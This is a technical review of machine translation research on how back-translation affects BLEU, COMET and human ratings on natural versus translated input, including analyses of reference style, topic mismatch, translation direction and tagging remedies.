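*BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) gives the example of a headline, "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The German reference keeps the English order, with the bells before the churches. A linguist paraphrased that reference as *Die Probleme in Harlems Kirchen lassen die Glocken von St. Martin verstummen*, roughly "The problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells of St. Martin". Both are correct, but a system that produced the second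 version and was scored against the first would get little credit beyond the words for the bells.

### Ratings by professional translators

In *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back-Translation*, Edunov and colleagues asked professional translators to rate systems trained with and without back-translation, without telling them which was which. The test had 500 natural and 500 translated sentences for each translation direction. Three translators scored each output from 1 to 100 for how correctly and completely it conveyed the source. They saw no reference translation, so its wording could not influence them. Edunov and colleagues then standardised each rater's scores, so that 0 is the rater's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

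For English to German, back-translation lowered BLEU on natural input from 33.7 to 32.3, while the human score rose from −0.18 to −0.05. The table shows the changes in all four directions. Translated input has two BLEU columns because the study scored the same output against both the natural sentence the input was translated from and a new human translation of the input back into the original language.

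| Direction | Natural input, BLEU | Natural input, human score | Translated input, BLEU with natural reference | Translated input, BLEU with translated reference | Translated input, human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −1.4 | +0.13 | +7.6 | +2.3 | +0.11 |
| German to English | −1.7 | +0.10 | +5.7 | −2.4 | +0.07 |
| English to Russian | +0.6 | +0.31 | +10.1 | +0.9 | +0.10 |
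| Russian to English | −2.6 | +0.25 | +8.5 | −5.7 | +0.09 |

The translators preferred the systems with back-translation in all eight comparisons, and every difference was statistically significant. In each direction, the improvement was larger on natural input than on translated input, the opposite of the pattern in the BLEU scores. That may be partly because the translated sentences were easier and left less to improve.

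The two BLEU columns for translated input show that the score depends on the kind of reference. On average, back-translation raised BLEU by 8.0 points against natural references but lowered it by 1.2 points when the same output was scored against translated ones. That loss is almost the same as the average loss on natural input (1.3 points), so in this study the kind of reference accounts for nearly all of the average gap between the two halves of the test set, although the effect varied a lot between directions. The large BLEU gains on translated input therefore probably exaggerate the improvement, since natural references favour output that reads like a native author's writing.

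Human judges and BLEU also disagreed in the WMT competitions. In 2018, human judges ranked Facebook-FAIR's English-to-German system first, but it was sixth by BLEU. In 2019, another system that relied on large-scale back-translation came first in the human evaluation and eighth by BLEU. These rankings are weaker evidence than the ratings above, because competing systems differ in much more than their use of back-translation.

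### Fluency and accuracy

Bogoychev and Sennrich had four native English speakers rate fluency and adequacy (how much of the meaning a translation preserves) separately, on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters scored three systems' French-to-English translations of 504 natural and 504 translated sentences. One system was trained on parallel data alone, one with back-translations and one with forward translations.

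| System | Adequacy, natural input | Fluency, natural input | Adequacy, translated input | Fluency, translated input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel data only | 4.18 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
| With back-translation | 4.15 | 4.05 | 4.14 | 4.10 |
| With forward translation | 4.10 | 3.60 | 3.98 | 3.70 |

On natural input, the differences in adequacy were not significant, but back-translation clearly improved fluency. Forward translation had the highest BLEU scores of the three on natural input in most test years, yet raters judged its output the least fluent.

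These ratings have two limitations. The raters often disagreed with each other, and their average agreement was only 0.16 for fluency and 0.26 for adequacy, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Also, the system they rated used the RNN's back-translations and had lost an average of 1.2 BLEU points on natural input. Nobody rated the system that used the transformer's back-translations, although that system had lost 2.3 points.

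Edunov and colleagues also found that native speakers rated systems trained with back-translation as more fluent. The raters compared pairs of outputs without seeing the source, with about 100 comparisons per direction. They preferred the back-translation system by 50 to 33 for English to German, 37 to 21 for English to Russian and 28 to 16 for German to English, and judged the remaining pairs equal. Edunov and colleagues report all three preferences as significant at the 5% level, but with so few comparisons, the two involving German would not be significant at that level on a two-sided sign test.

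They then looked for the same difference with language models. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text given the words before it, and perplexity summarises how badly it predicts the text. If the $N$ words have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$,

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A perplexity of 50 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

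For the first test, Edunov and colleagues translated 76 million English news sentences into German with each system and trained a separate language model on each set of translations. On German text that people had translated from English, the models' perplexities were nearly the same, 36.8 with back-translation and 37.2 without. On natural German, they were 57.4 and 82.2. The two systems' outputs were about equally close to translationese, but the output of the system trained with back-translation was much closer to natural German. This would explain why BLEU hardly distinguishes the systems when the reference is a translation, but not a loss of 6 or 12 points, since a system whose output is as close to translationese as before should not lose much for its style.

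The second test used one language model for each target language, trained on web text that was not used for back-translation. Output from the systems trained with back-translation had lower perplexity in all four directions, for example 48.6 versus 52.6 for English to German and 57.6 versus 68.6 for Russian to English. Edunov and colleagues recommend reporting a language model score alongside BLEU when human evaluation is impossible.

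However, perplexity depends on what a text is about as well as how fluent it is. Wang and colleagues compared two Chinese-to-English systems, one trained only on source-original pairs and the other only on target-original pairs. The first system's output had a perplexity of 31.0 and the second's 25.9, a difference of 20%. When the researchers replaced all nouns, verbs and adjectives with labels for their word class, the perplexities were 14.2 and 13.4, only 6% apart. Most of the original gap therefore came from content words. For example, Chinese place names are rare in English text, so a system that leaves them out gets a lower perplexity.

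Fluency comparisons that hide the source have a similar weakness, because raters cannot tell when a smooth sentence has dropped a name. The ratings that compare translations with the source are more reliable here, and they show no loss of meaning in any system Edunov and colleagues tested.

### Changing the reference, and changing the style

If translated references are the problem, references in a different style should give different rankings. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell tested this on the 1,997 English sentences of the 2019 WMT set. They asked linguists to paraphrase the German references as much as possible, using synonyms and different sentence structures while keeping the meaning. They then scored three English-to-German systems: one trained on parallel data alone, one with back-translation, and one whose output passed through an automatic post-editor, a second model that rewrites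 translations as more natural German.

| System | Human rating (0 to 100) | BLEU, standard reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel data only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With post-editing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Automatic scores based on the standard reference ranked the system that human raters liked least first, while scores based on the paraphrased reference matched the human ranking. Using the better of two ordinary translations for each sentence did not correct the ranking, which suggests that the problem was a style both translators shared rather than the quality of one reference.

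The matching word sequences show how this happens. The four-item sequence that Facebook's 2019 system most often shared with the standard reference was *, sagte er .* ("he said", with its punctuation), which matched 28 times. With the paraphrased reference, the most frequent matches were names and facts such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Paraphrased references also have drawbacks. The differences between the three systems shrank to a few tenths of a point, and raters judged the paraphrases slightly less accurate than the originals (81.8 against 85.3). But across all 22 English-to-German systems in the 2019 competition, paraphrasing raised the rank correlation between BLEU and human scores from 0.72 to 0.79.

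Post-editing results also suggest that BLEU can fall by six points without any loss of quality. In *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases*, Freitag, Caswell and Roy (2019) applied a post-editor to the output of an English-to-German system trained only on parallel data. On the natural half of the 2016 test set, BLEU fell from 38.2 to 32.2, but crowd-workers' average fluency rating rose slightly, from 4.49 to 4.59 out of 5, as did the share of translations they judged free of factual contradictions, from 94.4% to 95.0%. The fall in BLEU was as large as the worst English-to-German loss in Marie and colleagues' main experiment.

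Freitag, Caswell and Roy also had people rate a system trained with back-translations to which they had added random noise, such as missing and reordered words. Compared with parallel data alone, adding these back-translations raised fluency on the same natural sentences from 4.49 to 4.64 and accuracy from 94.4% to 95.8%. BLEU also rose, by 0.5 points, so the human ratings and the automatic score agreed in this case.

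Riley and colleagues used one English-to-French model to produce two kinds of output, so that they could separate style from the other effects of extra data. They used a classifier to tag the parallel pairs whose French side seemed natural. At test time, they could ask for natural French by adding the tag, or for translationese by leaving it out. None of the models that people rated used back-translation.

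On natural English input, steering this model towards translationese raised BLEU from 41.5 in the natural setting to 44.6 but made the output somewhat less fluent. French speakers preferred the natural setting's fluency in 30.7% of comparisons and the translationese setting's in 24.2%, with no preference in the rest. Steering had no clear effect on meaning, as adequacy scores did not differ significantly (4.72 out of 6 for the natural setting and 4.67 for the translationese setting).

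The comparison with an ordinary untagged model is weaker evidence against BLEU. That model scored 43.9 BLEU and 4.51 for adequacy, and the translationese setting beat it on both measures. Agreement on fluency was also low in this study, at 0.16 for the comparison between the two settings.

### COMET scores and beam search

*Text Style Transfer Back-Translation* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that back-translation can reduce quality on natural input. For English to German, the researchers combined 5.2 million parallel pairs with 226 million German news sentences and generated the English side in several ways. The table gives average scores for the 2014 to 2018 test sets.

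| Synthetic data | BLEU, natural input | COMET, natural input | COMET, translated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 50.1 | 59.7 |
| Beam search | 28.5 | 28.0 | 65.4 |
| Sampling | 32.7 | 54.5 | 69.5 |
| Beam search with noise | 36.2 | 53.4 | 66.9 |
| Beam search with tags | 36.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |

With plain beam search, COMET on natural input fell from 50.1 to 28.0, with a drop of at least 17 points in every test year. BLEURT, another neural score, fell from 71.8 to 66.2. With sampling, BLEU also fell on natural input, but COMET rose. The rise in COMET matches the human ratings in *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back-Translation*, where the English-to-German system also used sampling and about 226 million German sentences. COMET therefore seems to reflect human preferences in a case where BLEU does not, which makes its drop with beam search more credible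 as evidence of worse translations.

The style of the reference can affect COMET too, because COMET usually compares the output with a reference. In Edunov and colleagues' English-to-German test, BERTScore, a neural measure of similarity to the reference, fell slightly on natural input, from 0.849 to 0.843, although the translators' ratings rose. But the style of the reference is unlikely to explain a 22-point loss in COMET. All four back-translated systems trained on the same natural German sentences, and only the English side differed. If more natural German had lowered the score, the system trained on sampled data should have scored lower too.

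COMET fell much further with more synthetic data. On natural input from the 2018 test set, Wei and colleagues report that it fell from 58.7 to 53.5 with 24 million beam-search pairs, and to 35.3 in the experiment with 226 million. The change also depended on the kind of text. Outside news text, COMET fell from 34.8 to 18.5 on a set of talks, but only from 55.3 to 53.2 on Flores, a general test set, and it rose from 46.8 to 49.4 on medical text.

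Wei and colleagues collected human ratings only for Chinese to English, where they had 19.1 million parallel pairs and 20.4 million back-translated ones. Eight professional annotators scored 300 natural and 300 translated sentences from 1 to 5. On natural input, beam-search back-translation raised adequacy from 3.89 to 3.98, while fluency barely changed, from 4.52 to 4.51. These ratings don't contradict the German result, because the automatic scores also showed almost no loss in this setting. COMET rose from 34.2 to 36.2, and BLEU fell by only 0.1.

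Wang and colleagues' ratings are indirect evidence of harm. Six people compared translations of 500 Chinese sentences by two systems trained on the same number of sentence pairs. One system was trained only on source-original pairs and the other only on target-original pairs, which resemble back-translated data in having a natural target side. The raters preferred the source-original system in 37% of cases and the target-original system in 21%. The target-original system tended to omit content. In a sentence about the hairy crab as the best-known symbol of the town of Bacheng, it replaced the crab with "it" and the town with "the city". However, neither system used back-translation, and real training sets contain both kinds of pair. Wang and colleagues found that a system trained on all the data scored within 0.3 BLEU of the source-original one.

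### Which settings people have rated

The next table lists the settings with human ratings alongside two with large drops in automatic scores. The ratios count distinct sentence pairs, so they overstate the weight of synthetic data in Edunov and colleagues' English-to-German system, which trained on each real pair more often than on each synthetic one.

| Study and direction | Synthetic pairs per real pair | How the source side was generated | BLEU change on natural input | Human ratings on natural input |
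|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edunov and colleagues, English to German | Over 40 | Sampling | −1.4 | Higher |
| Freitag, Caswell and Roy, English to German | Over 40 | Beam search with noise | +0.5 and +1.0 (two test years) | Fluency and accuracy higher |
| Bogoychev and Sennrich, French to English | 1.4 | Sampling | −1.2 | Fluency higher, adequacy about the same |
| Wei and colleagues, Chinese to English | 1.1 | Beam search | −0.1 | Adequacy slightly higher, fluency about the same |
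| Wei and colleagues, English to German | Over 40 | Beam search | −6.7 | None |
| Marie and colleagues, English to French | 0.8 | Beam search | −6.5 | None |

None of these studies had people rate a system that was trained on untagged beam-search data and had a large drop in its automatic score. People did rate systems trained on very large amounts of synthetic data, but that data was generated with sampling or noise. They also rated systems trained on plain beam-search data, but with about as much real data as synthetic. A moderate ratio of synthetic to real data is not always safe, as the English-to-French row shows, so we can infer little from the Chinese-to-English ratings about the unrated case.

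In *Transforming machine translation* (Popel, Tomkova and colleagues, 2020), five professional translators rated the paper's English-to-Czech systems on natural English. All of those systems used back-translation, so there was no baseline for measuring its effect. However, the way a system trains on synthetic data can matter to readers. Alternating blocks of real and synthetic pairs, instead of shuffling them together, raised adequacy ratings by 0.4 and fluency ratings by 0.3 on a ten-point scale.

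For sampled or noised back-translations, a loss of one to three BLEU points on natural input is poor evidence of harm. When people rated such systems, they found the output at least as accurate and usually more fluent. Judging by COMET, large amounts of untagged beam-search data probably do reduce quality in English to German, but without human ratings it is hard to say how much a reader would notice. For English to French, the only evidence is BLEU. The largest loss there is 12.1 points, about twice the six-point drop that accompanied better human ratings after post-editing, so reference style is unlikely to explain all of it.

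## Why natural input suffers: style, subject matter or translation direction

Back-translated pairs differ in several ways from the pairs a system most needs. When a French-to-English system is trained on back-translated English news, the French side is machine-written, covers the stories that English-language papers cover, and is a translation of the English rather than its source. Style, subject matter and translation direction could each explain why BLEU falls on natural French. All three vary together in ordinary data, so researchers have built special test sets and training sets to separate their effects.

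### The same sentence in natural and translated form

If style is the cause, a model trained on machine-translated sources has adapted to simple, regular input and translates natural text less well. In *On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained with Back-Translation*, Edunov and colleagues tested this by changing only the style of the test sentences. They took natural sentences with existing human translations and had professional translators translate those translations back into the original language. Each test item then had a natural input and a twice-translated input, with the same content and the same reference translation. If back-translation had adapted a system to translated input, switching from the natural to the twice-translated input should help that system more than one trained only on parallel data.

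| Direction | BLEU gain from twice-translated input, parallel data only | Same gain, with back-translation | Difference | Gap to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +6.0 | +6.9 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| German to English | +6.6 | +7.0 | 0.4 | 7.4 |
| English to Russian | +11.5 | +12.1 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Russian to English | +6.1 | +6.4 | 0.3 | 11.1 |

The last column is back-translation's effect on the translated half of the ordinary test set minus its effect on the natural half. The style of the input accounts for at most a tenth of that gap. The translators' ratings show no special benefit either. In all four directions, the system without back-translation improved slightly more. For English to Russian, for example, it improved by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for the system with back-translation.

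The gains of 6 to 12 points probably overstate how much easier translated text is in general. The translators worked directly from the reference, so their sentences follow its wording, which helps any system reproduce the reference. This bias doesn't affect the comparison between the two systems.

A more serious limit is that people wrote the test inputs, while a machine wrote the training inputs. A model could depend on quirks of machine output that human translations lack, and this test would not detect that dependence. None of these systems lost more than 2.6 points on natural input, either. The result is good evidence that input style is not the main cause in systems like these, but it may not hold for systems with much larger losses.

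### What people write about in each language

Bogoychev and Sennrich point out that French newspapers report on local elections in Quebec, while the English news in the WMT test sets is mostly about American or international events. A French-to-English model trained on back-translated English news is therefore trained on different subjects from those in the French news it has to translate. Wang and colleagues call such differences in content "language coverage bias" and distinguish them from translationese, which doesn't depend on the topic.

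To study the effect, they first had to guess the original language of each training pair. They trained one language model on natural source-language text and another on natural target-language text, and gave each pair $(x, y)$ the score

$$\text{score} = \log P_{\text{source}}(x) - \log P_{\text{target}}(y) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant tuned on pairs of known origin. A high score means that the source sentence is typical of text in its own language and the target sentence is less so. On test sets with known origins, the method scored 84 to 92 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Wang and colleagues then treated the higher-scoring half of each training set as source-original and the other half as target-original, and trained separate models on them. These are the BLEU scores on natural input:

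| Direction | Target-original half | Source-original half | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 33.2 | 36.5 | 36.6 |
| Chinese to English | 20.6 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
| English to Japanese | 30.5 | 35.3 | 34.9 |
| Japanese to English | 15.4 | 17.9 | 18.5 |
| English to German | 39.3 | 41.7 | 42.3 |
| German to English | 37.4 | 42.5 | 42.2 |

The source-original half did about as well as the whole set in every direction. For Chinese to English, even the most source-original tenth of the data scored 23.7, higher than a target-original set five times as large. Raters in the human comparison described earlier also preferred the source-original system, by 37% to 21%.

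Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to vocabulary. They compared the word frequencies in the two halves using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. For distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$,

$$\text{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{m(w)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{m(w)}$$

The source-original and target-original halves of the English–Chinese data differed by 0.0075 over all words, 186 times the value for a random split. Nouns, verbs and adjectives differed much more (0.0150) than the remaining words (0.0026), as one would expect if topics mattered more than style. Training on the target-original half instead of the source-original half also lowered the accuracy of noun translation, by 8.0 points out of 100 for Chinese to English and 4.5 for German to English.

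Subject matter probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. For English to Japanese, Wang and colleagues found that noun accuracy differed by only 0.5 points, while BLEU differed by 4.8. The sorting method may also have made the target-original half look worse than it is. A pair with a garbled source sentence gets a low score, so noisy pairs tend to end up in that half whatever their origin. The two halves also differ in style and translation direction as well as topic.

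### Topic mismatch and the losses from back-translation

Wang and colleagues propose language coverage bias as another reason why back-translation hurts performance on natural input. Their back-translation results support this only weakly, because German accounts for the entire 0.8-point drop in the average score for translation into English.

If topics were the main cause, German should have the largest mismatch with English. Shen and colleagues developed a score for this. They represent each text by its topics, compute the average similarity $s$ between texts from the source language (S) and the target language (T), and divide the similarity across languages by the similarity within them:

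$$\text{topic match} = \frac{s_{ST} + s_{TS}}{s_{SS} + s_{TT}}$$

A value of 1 means the same mix of topics, and 0 means no overlap. The table combines their scores for social-media text with Wang and colleagues' measurements.

| Language paired with English | Topic match | Divergence of nouns, verbs and adjectives | BLEU change from back-translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.81 | 0.016 | −3.3 |
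| Chinese | 0.71 | 0.015 | +0.5 |
| Japanese | 0.61 | 0.029 | +0.3 |

Topic mismatch clearly doesn't predict these losses. German has the closest topic match with English of the three languages, yet it is the only one that lost. German also matches English more closely than Chinese does on the WMT news sets (0.79 versus 0.65), where only those two languages were measured. Three languages are too few to establish a pattern, and the strength of the starting model also varies among them.

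Shen and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which subject matter varied far more than anything else. They trained small French-to-English systems on 20,000 parallel pairs. They used European Parliament debates to represent text from the source language, and a mixture of debates and film subtitles, in varying proportions, for the target language. Each system could also use 100,000 sentences of monolingual text on either side.

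The gain from back-translation shrank as the share of subtitles grew. With subtitles only, forward translation did better, and back-translation needed about three times as much monolingual text to match it. Mismatched topics reduced the benefit, but back-translation always beat the system trained on parallel data alone, even with subtitles only, where the topic match was 0.29. A mixture of half debates and half subtitles had a topic match of 0.78, about the same as WMT's German–English news. However, these were low-resource systems, and Shen and colleagues tagged the two domains, which may have prevented some of the harm.

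Real low-resource pairs gave a similar result. For English to Burmese, where the topic match was 0.27, forward translation added 3.8 points and back-translation added 1.9. For Nepali to English, with a match of 0.64, forward translation added 1.7 points and back-translation added 1.9. But the Burmese experiment had 5 million English sentences for forward translation and 100,000 Burmese sentences for back-translation, so the amount of text may explain the difference as well as the topics do.

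Some test items in the double-translation data from Edunov and colleagues pair translated input with a translated reference, using either source-language or target-language news. If back-translation mainly helped with the target language's topics, its effect should be better on target-language news. On average, it changed BLEU by −0.7 on source-language news and by −1.2 on target-language news. Only English to German showed the expected advantage, with changes of −0.5 on source-language news and +2.3 on target-language news. The two kinds of item aren't perfectly matched, because translators produced the input from the reference in one case and the reference from the input in the other.

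### Separating style from topic with round-trip translation

Bogoychev and Sennrich used language models to compare the influence of style and topic directly. They trained one model on natural English news and another on French news that a machine had translated into English, and measured how well each predicted several kinds of English text. The most informative kind was English news that people had translated into French and a machine had translated back, because it keeps the topics of English news but has the style of a translation. The model trained on natural English should predict this text better than the other model if topic matters more than style, and worse if style matters more.

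| English test text | Topics | Perplexity, model trained on natural English | Perplexity, model trained on machine-translated French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural English | English news | 101.9 | 118.7 |
| English translated into French and back | English news | 98.0 | 99.7 |
| French translated by machine | French news | 102.3 | 94.4 |
| French translated by people | French news | 114.0 | 111.9 |

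The two models nearly tied on the round-trip text, and Bogoychev and Sennrich conclude that style and topic both matter and roughly cancel out. The table also allows a crude estimate of how much each contributes. The ratio of the second model's perplexity to the first's is 1.16 for natural English, 1.02 for the round-trip text and 0.92 for machine-translated French. Going from natural to round-trip text changes only the style, and going from there to translated French changes only the topics. On a logarithmic scale, style accounts for nearly three fifths of the total shift and topic for the rest.

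Some of that "style" is specific to machine output. The model trained on machine translations had a much clearer advantage on French news translated by machine than on French news translated by people. These figures also measure how similar the texts are, and a translation system's losses may not split in the same proportions.

Shen and colleagues found a different balance between style and topic using simpler classifiers. A classifier that used word frequencies could distinguish natural English sentences from twice-translated versions of the same sentences only 58% of the time. One that used only topics was right 52% of the time, barely above chance. But topics alone were enough to separate English-original sentences from sentences translated from German 64% of the time. By this measure topics are the stronger signal, although word frequencies don't capture word order, which may account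 for much of the style.

A translation model can evidently detect such signals in the source sentence. Bogoychev and Sennrich trained a French-to-English model on a mixture of forward translations and back-translations, and had it begin each output with a label for the original language. It labelled 83% of the training pairs correctly. On the test sets, it labelled 89% of natural French sentences as French, but it also gave that label to 51% of the sentences that people had translated into French, for an average accuracy of 69%. People had produced those translations, so the model can't have relied only on machine errors. It must have used either topics or features that human and machine translations share, and the experiment doesn't show which.

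*Bridging the Data Gap between Training and Inference* (2022) describes the same two problems in systems that learn to translate without parallel data, calling them a "style gap" and a "content gap". Adding forward translation during training improved BLEU on natural input but not on translated input. It also made the translation of names more accurate, which suggests that topics matter. But forward translation adds natural source text with both the right style and the right topics, so either could explain the gain in BLEU.

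### Which side came first

Translation direction may matter even when style and topic are similar. Suppose translators tend to replace several synonyms with one plain word. If the original text is German, several German words then correspond to one English word, which is easy for a German-to-English model to learn. If the original is English, one plain German word corresponds to several English ones, so the model has to guess among them, and the rarer German synonyms never appear in its input.

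Ni, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Original or Translated?*, studied translation direction using European Parliament speeches, for which records show the language each speaker used. They kept the number of training pairs constant and varied the share that was source-original. The table gives German-to-English BLEU scores on speeches and on the 2014 WMT news set.

| Source-original share of training pairs | Speeches, natural input | Speeches, translated input | News, natural input | News, translated input |
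|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.7 | 35.9 | 14.2 | 19.1 |
| 25% | 29.0 | 35.4 | 15.7 | 18.7 |
| 50% | 30.9 | 34.5 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| 75% | 31.5 | 31.9 | 16.9 | 16.3 |
| 100% | 31.3 | 27.1 | 16.0 | 12.9 |

Moving from 0% to 100% raised the score on natural speeches by 6.7 points and lowered it on translated ones by 8.8. On news, the score on natural input rose by only 1.8 points. The systems were much weaker on news, but the smaller gain suggests that part of the effect on speeches came from similar content in the training and test data.

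Most of the improvement on natural speeches came from the first quarter of source-original pairs, and almost none came beyond one half. Moderately diluting natural source text should therefore do little damage, while removing nearly all of it should do a lot. Back-translation is a milder change than the one in the table because it lowers the share of source-original pairs without removing any from the training set, whereas Ni and colleagues had to remove some to make room for other pairs.

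To control for content, Ni and colleagues paired each sentence from one direction with a sentence of similar length and meaning from the other, and trained new systems on the matched sets. For German to English, source-original training still had a 5.4-point advantage on natural input, about 80% of its former size. The share that remained was 69% for German to French, 57% for English to French and 45% for Spanish to French. These percentages are approximate because the matched sets were at most about half the size of the originals. In four other directions, the published columns for natural and translated input appear to be swapped.

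The matching was also loose. One published example pairs a sentence about a strong and democratic European Union with one about energy policy. Some differences in subject matter therefore remain, and the true effect of translation direction is probably smaller than these figures.

The translated references may account for part of the remaining advantage, because a model trained on source-original pairs learns to produce text that reads like a translation. Switching the output of Riley and colleagues' English-to-French model to translationese raised its score on natural input by 3.1 points, with no clear improvement in meaning. Ni and colleagues had no human ratings, so we can't tell from their results how much of the advantage readers would notice.

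### Forward translation, back-translation and what to report

Ni and colleagues also compared forward translation with back-translation, using half of each collection as parallel data and treating the other half as monolingual text. In the six directions among English, French and German, forward translation raised BLEU on natural speeches by 1.3 to 2.3 points more than back-translation did. For German to English, forward translation added 3.3 points and back-translation added 1.0.

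On natural news, forward translation led by at most half a point, a small margin for systems trained only once. Between Spanish and French, where the collections were less than half as large, back-translation did better on natural speeches. That fits Bogoychev and Sennrich's finding that forward translation is more sensitive to the quality of the system producing it. As one would expect with weak starting models, back-translation lowered the score on natural speeches in only two of these eight directions: English to German (−0.6) and French to Spanish (−0.1).

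Based on these results, Ni and colleagues recommend that researchers report scores on both natural and translated input, along with the direction of the training data if they know it. They dispute the common view that translated input inflates BLEU, since their German-to-English system scored higher on natural speeches (31.3) than on translated ones (27.1) when trained only on source-original data.

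Their advice makes sense for research on training data, since a single score would have hidden nearly everything in their table. It gives weaker support for bringing translated input back into competitions. Someone choosing a translation system normally wants to know how well it handles natural text, and higher scores on translated input can't make up for worse results on natural text.

### Sources written by people and by machines

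None of these explanations accounts for one contrast in Wang and colleagues' German-to-English results. Adding the target-original half of the parallel data to the source-original half lowered the score by 0.3 points, while adding as many back-translations as there were parallel pairs lowered it by 3.3. Both additions paired natural English targets with translated German sources, so they shared a translation direction and probably much of their subject matter. The main difference is that people had translated most of the target-original half into German, whereas a machine had produced the German in the back-translations.

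The back-translations reduced the source-original share further, from about 50% to 25%, while the parallel pairs reduced it from 100% to 50%. But Chinese and Japanese had the same proportions and showed no loss, so some property of the machine-made German is a likely cause. Wei and colleagues' English-to-German results support this, because systems trained on the same natural German differed widely depending on how a machine had generated the English side.

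The wording of the references is the best-supported explanation for losses of one to three BLEU points. In the double-translation test, the style of the input could account for less than one point. Translation direction had larger effects in Ni and colleagues' experiments, but those effects include the references' bias and some remaining differences in topic. Subject matter affects which words a system translates correctly and how much it gains from extra text, but it doesn't predict which language pairs lose points.

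Researchers could separate style from topic more cleanly by taking source-original pairs and replacing the natural source with a back-translation of the target. This would change only the source side and keep the topics of the source language. The test would be most useful on a system like the English-to-French system of Marie and colleagues, whose 12-point loss is far larger than any in the experiments described here.

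## Ways to keep the benefit of back-translation without the loss

Most remedies leave the natural target text unchanged and modify the machine-made source text. The simplest adds one token to the start of each machine-made source sentence.

### Noise and tags

Edunov and colleagues reported in 2018 that back-translations work better with random noise, and attributed this to greater variety in the source sentences. The usual method drops 10% of the words, blanks out another 10% and shuffles the rest, moving no word more than three places. "Raise the child, love the child" might become "Raise child love child, the". Caswell and colleagues suspected that noise helps by making sentences obviously synthetic, not by adding variety. The model could then keep what it learns from synthetic sentences apart from what it learns from real ones. If that is right, tagging the synthetic sentences should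 work just as well.

They first added noise to real English–German pairs, without any synthetic data. Scrambling every English sentence lowered BLEU only from 28.1 to 25.6 on the 2017 test set, although the model had never seen a well-formed English sentence in training. So noise by itself doesn't help, but it does little damage. They then added 24 million back-translated pairs in several forms.

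| English-to-German training data | Average BLEU, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.1 |
| With back-translations | 33.1 |
| With noised back-translations | 34.7 |
| With tagged back-translations | 34.8 |
| With noised and tagged back-translations | 34.5 |
| Noise on real and back-translated pairs | 32.1 |
| Noise on both, tags on the back-translations | 33.5 |

The last two rows are the most convincing. When the real sentences are noisy too, noise no longer distinguishes them from the synthetic ones, and adding a tag then raises the score by 1.5 points, about as much as adding noise to plain back-translations did. When the model trained on back-translations alone, noise lowered the score by 0.9 points, though the added variety should have helped there if variety mattered.

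For English to French, training on real pairs alone gave an average score of 32.8 over the 2008 to 2015 test sets. Adding plain back-translations lowered the score to 29.2, while adding back-translations with noise raised it to 33.8 and adding tagged ones raised it to 34.1. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the test sets mix natural and translated input. For English to Romanian, with only 0.6 million real pairs, adding plain back-translations raised the score from 28.3 to 32.6. Tagged back-translations did better than plain ones, at 33.0, and those with noise did worse, at 32.0.

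Caswell and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that a translation model places on each source word as it produces an output word. For $m$ output words and $n$ source words, with weight $\alpha_{ij}$ on source word $j$ for output word $i$, they computed

$$H = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$$

The value is 0 if each output word depends on a single source word and 1 if the weights are spread evenly. It was 0.50 for the model trained on real pairs, 0.46 with plain back-translations and 0.60 with tagged ones. With plain back-translations, each output word also drew mostly on the source word in the same position, which suggests word-by-word translation. This is weak evidence, because the model with both noise and tags had a value of 0.49 and still translated well.

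### Tags on natural and translated input

Marie and colleagues repeated their experiments with tags and scored natural and translated input separately. The table gives average changes in BLEU compared with a model trained without back-translations. The larger set has up to 150 million back-translated sentences.

| Direction | Natural input, 25 million, no tags | Natural input, 25 million, tags | Natural input, larger set, tags | Translated input from 2014 on, 25 million, no tags | Translated input from 2014 on, 25 million, tags |
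|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −1.5 | +0.2 | −0.7 | +7.6 | +5.1 |
| English to German | −3.9 | +0.6 | −0.1 | +2.9 | +3.8 |
| French to English | −4.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 | +4.6 | +2.1 |
| English to French | −6.5 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +6.3 | +2.9 |

On natural input, the tagged system beat the untagged one in every test. Its gain on translated input was smaller in three directions, but this matters little to most users. With the larger set, however, the tagged systems did slightly worse than the model without back-translations in three of the four directions, though still far better than the untagged ones.

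In low-resource experiments by Marie and colleagues, tags added between 1.0 and 1.7 points on natural input in three of the four directions. The researchers call the effect of tags negligible, which is true of whole test sets.

They also put the tag on the test sentences so that the model would treat them as back-translations. This lowered scores on natural input by 2.0 to 11.1 points. In all eight tests, the score fell below that of the system trained without tags, so the tagged model had still learned the harmful behaviour but normally showed it only on tagged input. On translated input, the tag raised the score in six of eight tests, by up to 3.6 points.

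Copying is one example of this behaviour. In Caswell and colleagues' English-to-German system, 8.9% of the output words also appeared in the source sentence, and tagging the input raised that to 10.7%. The copying rate was 11.4% in the back-translated training data and 5.9% in the real pairs.

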